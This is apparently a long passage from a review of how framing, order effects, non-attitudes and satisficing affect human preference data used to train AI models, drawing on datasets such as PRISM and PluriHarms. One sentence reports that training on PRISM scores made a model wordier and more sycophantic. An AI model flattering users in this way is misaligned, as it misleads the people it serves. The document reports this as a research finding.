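Changing the type of answer produces preference reversals, and changing only the description of the options can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Both groups had the same two options, but 72 per cent chose the sure programme when the text described lives saved, and only 22 per cent when it described deaths.

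Tversky and Kahneman argue that the wording sets the point from which people measure outcomes. People like to make sure of a gain, such as saving 200 people when the comparison is 600 deaths, but they will gamble to avoid a loss, such as losing 400 when the comparison is no deaths.

The effect has replicated at about half its original size. For the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The standardized difference between the two versions was about 0.6, compared with 1.13 in the original. If choices are centred on an even split, a difference of 0.6 means about 63 per cent of people choose the sure programme in one version and 37 per cent in the other.

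The framing effect also varies with what people were doing beforehand. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had a chatbot give people a problem of the same type after a short conversation. Some had answered easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked certain music. Others had compared performers whose fees and ratings the chatbot gave relative to one another, and had to remember the details. The framing effect was 0.21 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, after the easy conversation and 0.73 after the demanding one. Around an even split, these are gaps of about 10 and 36 percentage points, and the smaller effect was not statistically significant. An annotator who has spent two hours on long technical answers may be more like the second group. But mental load did not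 strengthen every kind of framing. When the chatbot gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes, the effect was weak after the easy conversation and, if anything, weaker after the demanding one.

Some researchers doubt that readers take the two versions of the disease problem to mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open, and a reader may take it to mean "at least 200". "400 people will die" may also mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version, and people who switch between versions are responding sensibly to what they read. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people did read the numbers this way, and that the framing effect vanished when the problem was worded with "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". Simmons and Nelson also added "exactly" and still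 found the effect, so this reading probably explains at most part of it. The objection matters more for annotation, where instructions are looser than the disease problem and much easier to read in two ways.

People are also more consistent when they see both versions, because some of them notice that the problem is the same. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who do not. The wording of the first version swayed both groups equally. When they later saw the other version, those who enjoy thinking hard were more likely to stick to their earlier answer. They may have had an underlying preference that the wording obscured, or they may only have wanted to be consistent with their first answer. Annotators usually work from a single set of instructions, so they have no second version to compare.

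### One at a time or side by side

The student said that his valuation changed when he had nothing to compare the bet with. Hsee (1996) later studied this effect in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* by asking people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered $24 on average for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

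Hsee explains this by arguing that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When two dictionaries are side by side, the number of entries becomes easy to judge and matters more than the cover. Similarly, an AI answer that leaves out an important warning could be rated higher when judged alone, if the annotator notices the omission only when another answer includes the warning. Seeing both options probably leads to a better judgment of the dictionaries. This is less clear for differences that nobody would notice or care about outside a comparison, because a user normally reads only one answer.

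Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) made the strongest version of this argument in "Coherent Arbitrariness". They showed business students a series of products and had them write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each product, then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although the overall level of their prices was arbitrary, the students ordered the products sensibly. Almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an average one.

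Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated this kind of experiment with ordinary goods and found only very weak effects of the arbitrary number, so the gap between $16 and $56 should not be taken as typical. Still, consistent scores can depend on an arbitrary starting point. An annotator who gave the first answer she read a 4 out of 7 for no particular reason could score every later answer sensibly in relation to it. Another annotator who started at 6 could be just as consistent, with scores two points higher.

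### Annotators who did not notice a swapped answer

Wu brought the idea to AI annotation using a method from research on "choice blindness". In the original experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then showed them the face they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time.

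Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, under a heading saying they had selected it as better, and asked for a written justification. On four trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants reported the swap in only 18 of the 200 trials, leaving 91 per cent unreported (plus or minus about four points). Thirty-nine of the 50 people reported none of their four swaps.

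One participant, judging answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one that explained the association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate. In 42 of the 200 trials, the justification likewise drew on the rejected answer. In 71 it was too vague to fit either answer in particular. In 69 it still matched the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the person had not objected to the one on the screen. Those people apparently still remembered their reasons. AI models did most of this sorting, with some manual checks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

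Wu treats the result as evidence that annotators construct their preferences, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can prefer A to B every time she reads them together and still not notice, a moment later, that A has been swapped for B. The texts were unfamiliar, the page showed no labels, and the rejected answer was not there for comparison. Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, and lists repeat testing as future work.

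The swap is also unlike ordinary annotation, where a company records the annotator's first choice and nobody then shows her the other answer and asks her to defend it. So the figure of 91 per cent is not an error rate for preference data, and Wu's separate experiment on deliberately corrupted labels does not change that. The finding would matter more directly if a company had annotators review their past choices or write explanations afterwards as a quality check. Participants' justifications for swapped answers were as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the annotator had that reason when she chose. Wu also cites research in which people who had been given the wrong face went on to favour it in later choices, so in that case defending the face did help to create a preference for it.

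### What a constructed preference can still reveal

Even if annotators do build their preferences on the spot, their answers still carry information. In the contingent weighting formula, an answer that is both more accurate and clearer than the other wins at every value of w, so it should win however the question is put. A change of format or wording can reverse the result only when one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. On the error view, people should change their minds about pairs that are close in value. On the constructive view, reversals depend on whether the two answers are good in different ways, and people may feel strongly about such a pair each time they judge it, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did.

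For those pairs, the preference still contains information about which qualities the person weighs when asked that way. In 1993, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic criticized surveys that ask people to put a price on the environment. They argued that if a survey helps to create the values it records, its designers should take responsibility for how it does so. They recommended breaking a complex judgment into separate dimensions and having people weigh these explicitly. An annotator comparing the back-pain answers would judge accuracy, clarity and completeness separately, then say how much each should count. The result would still depend on the procedure, since somebody has to choose the dimensions. But other people could see the weights and argue about them, which they cannot do when an annotator only clicks on the left-hand answer.

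## The view that some answers express no preference, or answer a different question

An annotator can weigh accuracy against clarity only if she has a view of both. She may have no view, or she may be answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

### Opinions that changed almost at random

Political scientists found that some survey answers express no preference long before anyone trained a reward model. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Only about 13 in 20 people stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

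If people had really changed their minds, the share on each side would probably have moved, but it barely did. People should also have drifted further in four years than in two, yet the answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as the answers from 1958 did. Converse proposed instead that some people hold an opinion and never change it, while everyone else answers at random. This "black-and-white" model fitted the housing question closely and other questions less well. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he called such unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

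The model implies a great deal of guessing. A guesser repeats herself half the time, so if g is the share of guessers,

0.65 = (1 − g) + g/2

and g is 0.70. Half of these guessers, 35 per cent of everyone, would give the same answer twice by luck. They would outnumber the 30 per cent who had a real opinion, so a repeated answer is poor evidence that a particular person holds one.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. If everyone has an opinion but the question is so vague that people often report it wrongly, a repeat rate of 65 per cent means that each person gives her usual answer about 77 per cent of the time. Once Achen corrected for errors in the answers, the underlying opinions looked very stable. The size of the error also had little to do with people's education or interest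 in politics. If missing opinions caused the instability, uninterested people should have been much less stable than the rest, so Achen attributed it to the questions instead.

Repeated answers alone can hardly settle this dispute. When a question has two sides, both accounts predict that someone who switched between the first two interviews has an even chance of switching again, and that someone who gave the same answer twice has a 73 per cent chance of giving it a third time. Their predictions first differ at a fourth interview, and only slightly. If 70 per cent of people were guessing, 39 per cent would give the same answer all four times, against 36 per cent if everyone had an opinion and reported it with error. Which account is right still matters to anyone who writes instructions for annotators, because a clearer question helps only people who have an opinion.

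### Samples and shortcuts

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that most people are in neither of Converse's groups. They hold many considerations for and against a policy, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a person has six considerations in favour and four against, and each time she is asked she recalls three at random and follows the majority. She will answer in favour two times out of three but, if asked twice, will give the same answer only 56 per cent of the time. That is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, although she has thought about the question and leans one way. When Zaller and Feldman asked people what had come to mind as they answered, those who mentioned conflicting considerations gave less stable answers.

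This is close to a constructed preference, and it has similar limits. Zaller later wrote that his book-length version of the theory left out several kinds of voter, including "issue publics", people who care about one issue and whose attitudes are harder to shape. An annotator who has lived with back pain for years may have views about it that are similarly hard to shape.

Jon Krosnick's *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991) describes how people answer survey questions with less effort. To answer well, a person has to work out what the question means, search her memory, combine what she finds into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the available answers. People who find this hard, or who lose interest, skip some of the work. They take the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question states, give every item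 the same score, or pick at random. Krosnick called this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough. A satisficing annotator may well have a preference and would discover it if she read both answers. She may also be very consistent, for example if she leaves every slider in the middle.

### Consistent answers to another question

Measurement invariance is the requirement that a question measure the same thing in different people or groups. Two people who hold the same view should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

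P(answer | view, group) = P(answer | view)

Suppose two annotators are asked which of two answers about back pain is more helpful. Answer A explains more, and answer B is more reassuring. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and picks A, while the other takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" and picks B. They may still agree about which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. Since each annotator answers consistently, repeating or reordering the question will not reveal that they read it differently. A developer who sees only their choices may conclude that they have different values and train a model for each, when a clearer question would have removed the disagreement.

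Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for such cases. One is differential item functioning analysis, which tests whether people from different groups answer a particular question differently even when their other answers match. Another is interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions. Interviews would be useful for interpreting the scores in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Annotators barely changed their own scores on repeated pairs. They agreed with one another moderately well about whether two AI answers were similar in form (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61), but much less about whether they were similar in meaning (0.33). Each annotator may have consistently applied their own idea of what "similar in meaning" meant, but the same scores would result if they all understood the phrase identically and judged the texts differently.

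### Inconsistent scores in two AI datasets

In April 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two collections of human judgments about AI. The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 AI models and scored the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. The second was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people read the same 150 requests to an AI assistant and scored how harmful a helpful reply to each would be, from 0 to 100.

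Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meanings of texts to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this measure, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

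They then narrowed the PRISM pairs to exact repeats, in which one person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same message. This left 44 inconsistent pairs, with an average gap of 35 points. The researchers read them and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | What the scores are taken to reflect | Example | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
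| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration stood out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real view that has not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

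The most extreme case in PluriHarms involved two requests for help with running a nuclear reactor dangerously. One annotator gave 100 to the request about overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, but 0 to the one about manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the requests equivalent and attribute the gap to a constructed preference.

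Finally, they compared annotators and found that the more consistent half scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators would change the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6 per cent of requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend towards leniency rather than varying evenly around a shared view.

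### Pairs that were not equivalent

The inconsistency rate of 35.7 per cent for PluriHarms includes many sensible answers. To create the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions, from benign to clearly harmful, of each of several thousand requests, and kept at most two versions of each. Two similar requests in PluriHarms may therefore be versions of the same request, written to differ only in harm. Seven pairs passed the similarity threshold, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of them differed in meaning. In one, a question about how a school records and shares grades scored 28 on average, and a question about which personal details the school records scored 51.

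On these four pairs, annotators gave the worse request a score more than 15 points higher in 106 of 392 comparisons, just as the researchers expected. The total of 240 inconsistencies includes all 106. (The main text of the paper defines a consistent answer on these pairs as a gap of 15 points or less, but only the definition in the appendix, a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction, fits the total.)

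The three remaining pairs are a fairer test, and 16.7 per cent of comparisons on them differed by more than 30 points. One pair consists of two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and each scored 6.2 on average. Another pair asks how to look for security flaws in an app. Although 22 per cent of annotators gave its two versions scores more than 30 points apart, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, as they would if people were making errors around a steady judgment. Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift, from 79.6 to 64.7. Its milder version asks about maximizing power output, which some readers may have taken for an engineering question. Nobody scored the same PluriHarms request twice, so the data can't show how much the scores would have moved if the wording had stayed the same.

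In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, people gave different scores to replies that differed at least slightly. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a rate of 54.9 per cent for PRISM, from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM asked people to score several replies to each message, so this pool probably contains many pairs of different replies to the same message.

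The fixed threshold also makes some people look consistent because they use a narrow part of the scale. Someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 can never give two scores 15 points apart. When the researchers used each person's own spread of differences as the threshold, in a wider pool of pairs, the rate of inconsistency fell from 54 to 46 per cent in PRISM and from 37 to 31 per cent in PluriHarms. Much of the inconsistency therefore does not come from the 15-point rule.

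### What the "Hello" scores can show

The 57 per cent in the table is the share of non-attitudes among 44 pairs that the researchers selected for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say they cannot estimate the share among all annotations. The 25 non-attitudes make up under 4 per cent of the 683 similar pairs, although the share among exact repeats could be higher. The three scores for "Hello" alone can form three pairs.

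Exact repeats in PRISM were also accidental. They arose when a model produced the same words again, which happens most easily with greetings and thanks. Eighteen of the 44 pairs were such small talk, and the researchers classified all 18 as non-attitudes. They offer this match as evidence for their categories, but they had assigned the categories largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were almost certain to be classified that way.

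People in PRISM also saw replies to their opening message from up to four models on one screen, and the model they scored highest continued the conversation. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might deserve 100 beside three clumsy replies and 10 beside three better ones, particularly if the person was using the slider to choose which model to talk to. The score of 50 has a simpler possible explanation. Kirk and colleagues found spikes in the scores at 1, 50 and 100, and they attribute the one at 50 to people who did not move the slider. An untouched slider may be satisficing, but it doesn't show that the person judged the greeting mediocre. The survey in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) started its sliders at random positions to keep a default from influencing answers.

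Annotators may have scored some of the repeats at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. In one of the non-attitudes, a person scored the same reply 100 and 50. The reply answered a thank-you message and mentioned tips on investing money. She is unlikely to have received such a specific reply in two separate conversations, so she probably saw it twice on one screen, scored one copy and left the other slider at 50.

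The PRISM scores contain a usable signal, whatever share of them express no preference. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a small language model on the pooled scores and brought back 530 of the original participants two years later. In blind conversations, the participants preferred the trained model to the same model without this training. The training also made the model wordier and more sycophantic, so it may have partly learned tastes that people would not endorse on reflection.

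### Strict annotators and flipped labels

The 13-point difference depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her scores within a theme by the variance expected in an equally large random sample of her scores. A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary about as much within the theme as across all topics, which they take as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But requests on one theme can range from mild to appalling, and an annotator who distinguishes between them carefully will get a higher ratio than one who doesn't.

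People who give high scores can also look consistent because they run out of scale. Simply giving everything a 95 or so would not help an annotator, since her variance would be small both within the theme and overall. The ceiling matters when it compresses her scores for serious requests more than her other scores. Imagine two annotators who rank nine requests in the same order and make no errors:

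| | Five serious requests on one theme | Four milder requests | Ratio for the theme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict annotator | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.15 |
| Lenient annotator | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.48 |

Their scores have the same variance overall, but the strict annotator appears three times as consistent. On a theme made up of mild requests, the bottom of the scale would make the lenient annotator look more consistent instead, so the size of the effect in PluriHarms depends on the mix of themes. Carelessness could also contribute. Random scores average about 50, so careless annotators will seem lenient if attentive people would score most requests above 50.

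The figure of 18.6 per cent seems to combine the results of two different filters. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took the majority label. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3 per cent, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, but only the 17 flips come from removing the inconsistent annotators. Some labels would flip with any half of the annotators, especially since Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. The appendix gives no figure for random halves, so it is unclear how many of the 17 flips are due to consistency.

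### Inattention and cost

A sceptic could attribute all of this to inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks and judged clear cases well, and that they vary with content and wording. Li and colleagues had excluded the eight people who failed any of three checks. The remaining 100 gave plainly harmful requests an average of 92 and plainly benign ones an average of 6.6. This rules out a large group of people clicking at random throughout, but not occasional lapses. Three checks can easily miss lapses in a task with a median length of 65 minutes, and an average over 100 people is weak evidence about any one of them.

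The researchers could not predict the inconsistency ratio from annotators' age, education, politics or psychological traits, which is a better argument against blaming bad annotators. The ratio also varied more between themes than between people. Achen found something similar in the political interviews. Here too, the cause may be the items rather than the annotators, although some themes contain a wider range of requests, which could also explain the variation.

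Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a small number of repeats helps, in reply to the objection that such checks cost too much. In their example, 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5 per cent of them adds $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If an annotator's true rate of giving the same answer is 70 per cent, 20 yes-or-no repeats give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank the other annotators.

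## Whether order changes the answer

Order can affect an annotator's judgments in three ways. When she compares two answers, her choice may depend on which one appears first on the screen. The item she judged just before may still be on her mind. If she answers several questions about one item, each answer can influence the next. Shuffling the order corrects for some of these effects much better than others.

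### Position on the screen

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking people which pair was the best quality. Of the 52 people asked, 12 per cent chose the leftmost pair, 17 and 31 per cent chose the next two, and 40 per cent chose the rightmost. Chance would produce a pattern this uneven only about once in 70 tries. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers habitually look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen everything, which favours whatever they see last.

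The stockings were identical, but annotators comparing AI answers can usually find real differences to base a choice on, and the position gap in HelpSteer2-Preference was much smaller. The second answer won 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, which is too much for chance over some 9,000 tasks. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Wang and colleagues also suggest a recency effect, in which the answer people read last makes a stronger impression.

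The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings don't show whether the second answers were better or were favoured because they came last. The second answer got the higher rating in 39.3 per cent of tasks and the first in 33.9 per cent, a gap close to the 5.1 points in the preferences. Better second answers would produce this gap, but so would recency, since the annotators rated both answers as part of the same task. Preference strength is more informative. Slight preferences account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points (18.5 per cent of tasks for the second answer, 14.8 for the first). The average preference was only 0.065 on a scale from −3 to 3, which implies that the "much better" verdicts split almost evenly. If stronger models had written noticeably more of the second answers, those answers should also have won more of these verdicts. A small bias towards the last answer would matter mainly where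 annotators could hardly choose, so a position effect seems somewhat more likely. Even if position explains the whole gap, the effect is only about 0.13 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested directly for a position effect. People compared answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages, and the researchers repeated a random 10 per cent of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. On average, more than 90 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same. Each verdict appears to be the majority view of three annotators, though, which can hide a lot of individual switching. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and each annotator independently gives her usual one 87 per cent of the time. A single annotator would then repeat her verdict only 77 per cent of the time, but two majorities of three would agree 91 per cent of the time.

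A third test, by Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, was less reassuring. It had 75 crowdworkers judge 15 pairs of answers each, in both orders. The instructions told workers to open answer A before answer B, so they also read the answer in the first position first. The researchers called a judgment biased if the worker chose the same position both times. They put the human rate at 20 per cent, which is apparently the larger of two shares, one for choosing the first position twice and one for choosing the last position twice. Someone tossing a coin would score 25 per cent on each, so the workers' result was not far from chance.

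But the workers may have had no preference for either position. A worker who picks the better answer 72 per cent of the time, whatever its position, and sees each pair in both orders will choose the first position twice on 0.72 × 0.28, or 20 per cent, of pairs, and the last position twice equally often. Only a difference between these two shares would reveal a position effect, and Koo and colleagues report just one of them.

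| | Ties allowed | What the researchers counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Wins for the second answer minus wins for the first | 5.1 points |
| Watts and colleagues | Yes | Verdicts that stayed the same after a swap | Over 90% |
| Koo and colleagues | No | Pairs on which a worker chose the same position twice | 20% (25% by coin toss) |

### Why the position results differ

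These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. If position settles five verdicts in every hundred and annotators judge the other 95 on merit, the second answer will win by five points, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, and 95 per cent of verdicts will stay the same when the answers are swapped, which fits *PARIKSHA*. Guessing also changes verdicts after a swap. An annotator who guesses on 20 pairs in a hundred will reverse herself on about ten of them without leaning towards either position. The share of verdicts that change therefore reflects guessing as well as position effects. The difference in wins isolates the lean towards one position, but only if equally good answers appear in both positions.

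Order probably also matters more when the two answers are close in quality. In Feng and colleagues' test, the verdicts on the two orders conflicted more than twice as often when both answers came from a single model as when they came from models of very different ability. Many of Watts and colleagues' comparisons were uneven, since they compared leading models with small ones that had no special training in Indian languages. Koo and colleagues used questions that two models may easily answer equally well, such as whether basil is safe from an excess of vitamin D.

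An annotator who finds two answers equally good can call a tie in either order if the task allows it. Otherwise she has to pick one, and the order may affect her choice. In *PARIKSHA*, annotators called a tie in 47 per cent of the cases where both answers contained invented claims, and chose a winner in the other 53 per cent.

Longer answers could make order matter more or less. A reader may have forgotten much of the first answer by the end of a long second one, but long answers also give her more to tell them apart. Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words, and none of these teams varied length on its own. Koo and colleagues' workers may also have looked more consistent than they were because they remembered their earlier choices. All 30 of a worker's comparisons concerned the same question, and half of them were reversed copies of the other half. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through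 a Multidimensional Lens* used a safer design for its similarity ratings, with at least 12 other items between each pair and its reversed copy.

### What the annotator has just judged

A mild insult may look milder after a vicious one. Psychologists call this contrast, because the earlier item pushes the judgment away from itself. The opposite is assimilation, in which the mild insult looks worse because it follows a vicious one. A simple formula covers both:

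reported value = own value − c × (value of previous item − average value)

If c is positive, the formula describes contrast, and if it is negative, assimilation. At zero, the previous item has no influence.

*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) found a large contrast effect when 1,007 people labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Annotators marked tweets of middling severity as hate speech 51 per cent of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, and 33 per cent of the time after seeing more hateful ones. If a project used the majority view of three such annotators, it would label a typical middling tweet as hate speech about half the time in the first case and a quarter of the time in the second. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, again found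 that judgments changed with the order of the items.

Annotators sometimes notice contrast themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), and two of them scored 250 of the texts again four months later. One told the researchers that after several subjective texts in a row, she might have begun looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text as more objective than she otherwise would have. The scores can't confirm this, because the researchers had chosen most of the 250 texts for the sharp disagreement between annotators the first time, and scores that are extreme partly by accident tend to be less extreme on a second attempt, whatever the order.

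The influence can also go the other way. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for correlations between each label and the one before it in three crowdsourced datasets, and found clear evidence of both contrast and assimilation. An influential account by the psychologists Herbert Bless and Norbert Schwarz suggests that people assimilate when they treat the earlier item as part of what they are judging, and contrast when they use it as a standard of comparison. Annotators would then tend to assimilate two messages from one conversation and contrast two unrelated tweets.

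Successive judgments can also alternate for reasons other than contrast. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. They argue that people expect good and bad cases to alternate more often than they do, so a judge who has just said yes expects the next answer to be no. An annotator who has marked three tweets in a row as hate speech may likewise feel that a harmless one is due, even if the first three don't make the fourth look any milder to her.

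Sometimes the earlier items contain information the annotator ought to use. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, recorded 28 people talking about subjects such as an embarrassing moment or their greatest accomplishment, and cut the recordings into clips of about 12 seconds. Crowdworkers rated how excited and how positive the speaker sounded. Some heard clips from all the speakers in random order, while others heard the clips from one section of a recording in sequence. The average ratings hardly differed. Excitement averaged 3.62 in random order and 3.69 in sequence, and positivity averaged 5.26 in random order and 5.37 in sequence.

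Workers who heard the clips in sequence came closer to the speakers' own ratings of their feelings. For recordings made after the university's exam period, the average gap between workers' and speakers' excitement ratings was 1.82 points in random order and 1.67 in sequence. But workers who heard the clips in random order agreed with each other slightly more, so choosing the order with higher agreement would have meant choosing the less accurate ratings. The advantage of sequence may be partly artificial, because speakers rated their feelings once per section rather than once per clip. Listeners who had formed an impression of the whole section were therefore judging something closer to what the speakers had reported.

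### Which question comes first

Even if an annotator sees each item alone, one question about it can change her answer to the next. In a 1948 survey, interviewers asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to report from the United States, and whether American reporters should be free to report from Communist countries. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 36 per cent would let them in, compared with 73 per cent when it came second. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55 and 75 per cent, as they report in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Apparently, people who have just said that American reporters should have access find it awkward to refuse the same access to Communist reporters.

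David Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, found both assimilation and contrast in Gallup polls. Bill Clinton was called honest and trustworthy by 50 per cent of people asked about him first and 57 per cent of those asked about Al Gore first. Gore got 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent after Clinton, so the two men's ratings moved towards each other (assimilation). With the Republicans Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the ratings moved apart (contrast). The gap between them was 19 points when each came first and 31 when each came second.

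For annotation, the best-known result comes from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, who reported on the same 1,007 annotators and 20 tweets. Some annotators chose a label on a single screen. Others answered two questions on separate screens, starting with either hate speech or offensive language. *Annotation Sensitivity* gives the shares of the first two labels, and the last column here is the remainder:

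| | Hate speech | Offensive language only | Neither, or no label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Annotators marked 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second. The influence of one question on the other may not explain the whole 7.3-point difference, because the second question appeared only after certain answers to the first, as Eckman and colleagues explain. Annotators who started with offensive language saw the hate speech question only if they had said that the tweet was offensive, so they did not see it for about 27 per cent of the labels. Those who thought a tweet hateful but not offensive, perhaps because it expressed contempt in polite language, had no way to say so.

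The order also changed the quickest way through the task. Answering "yes" finished the tweet when hate speech came first, while answering "no" finished it when offensive language came first. Survey researchers have found that people sometimes give false answers to avoid follow-up questions. Annotators in a hurry would therefore report more hate speech when that question came first, which matches the direction of the difference in the table. The *Annotation Sensitivity* researchers later asked both questions about every tweet, and the gap shrank to 1.4 points, with hate speech reported at 29.6 per cent when it came first and 28.2 per cent when it came second. They used different tweets, so the follow-up rule may not explain the whole change, but the 7.3-point difference is poor evidence for an effect of question order alone.

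### What randomizing the order achieves

Randomization works best against position effects. If each answer appears in each position equally often, position favours neither, and the better answer should win more often overall. But the measured strength of the preference may still be wrong. Suppose answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, but appearing on the left adds 3. A will win 98 per cent of the time on the left and only 12 per cent on the right, or 55 per cent on average. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to that average gives a gap of 0.2 instead of 1, so a clear preference looks like a near tie. For a position effect as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, this error is negligible.

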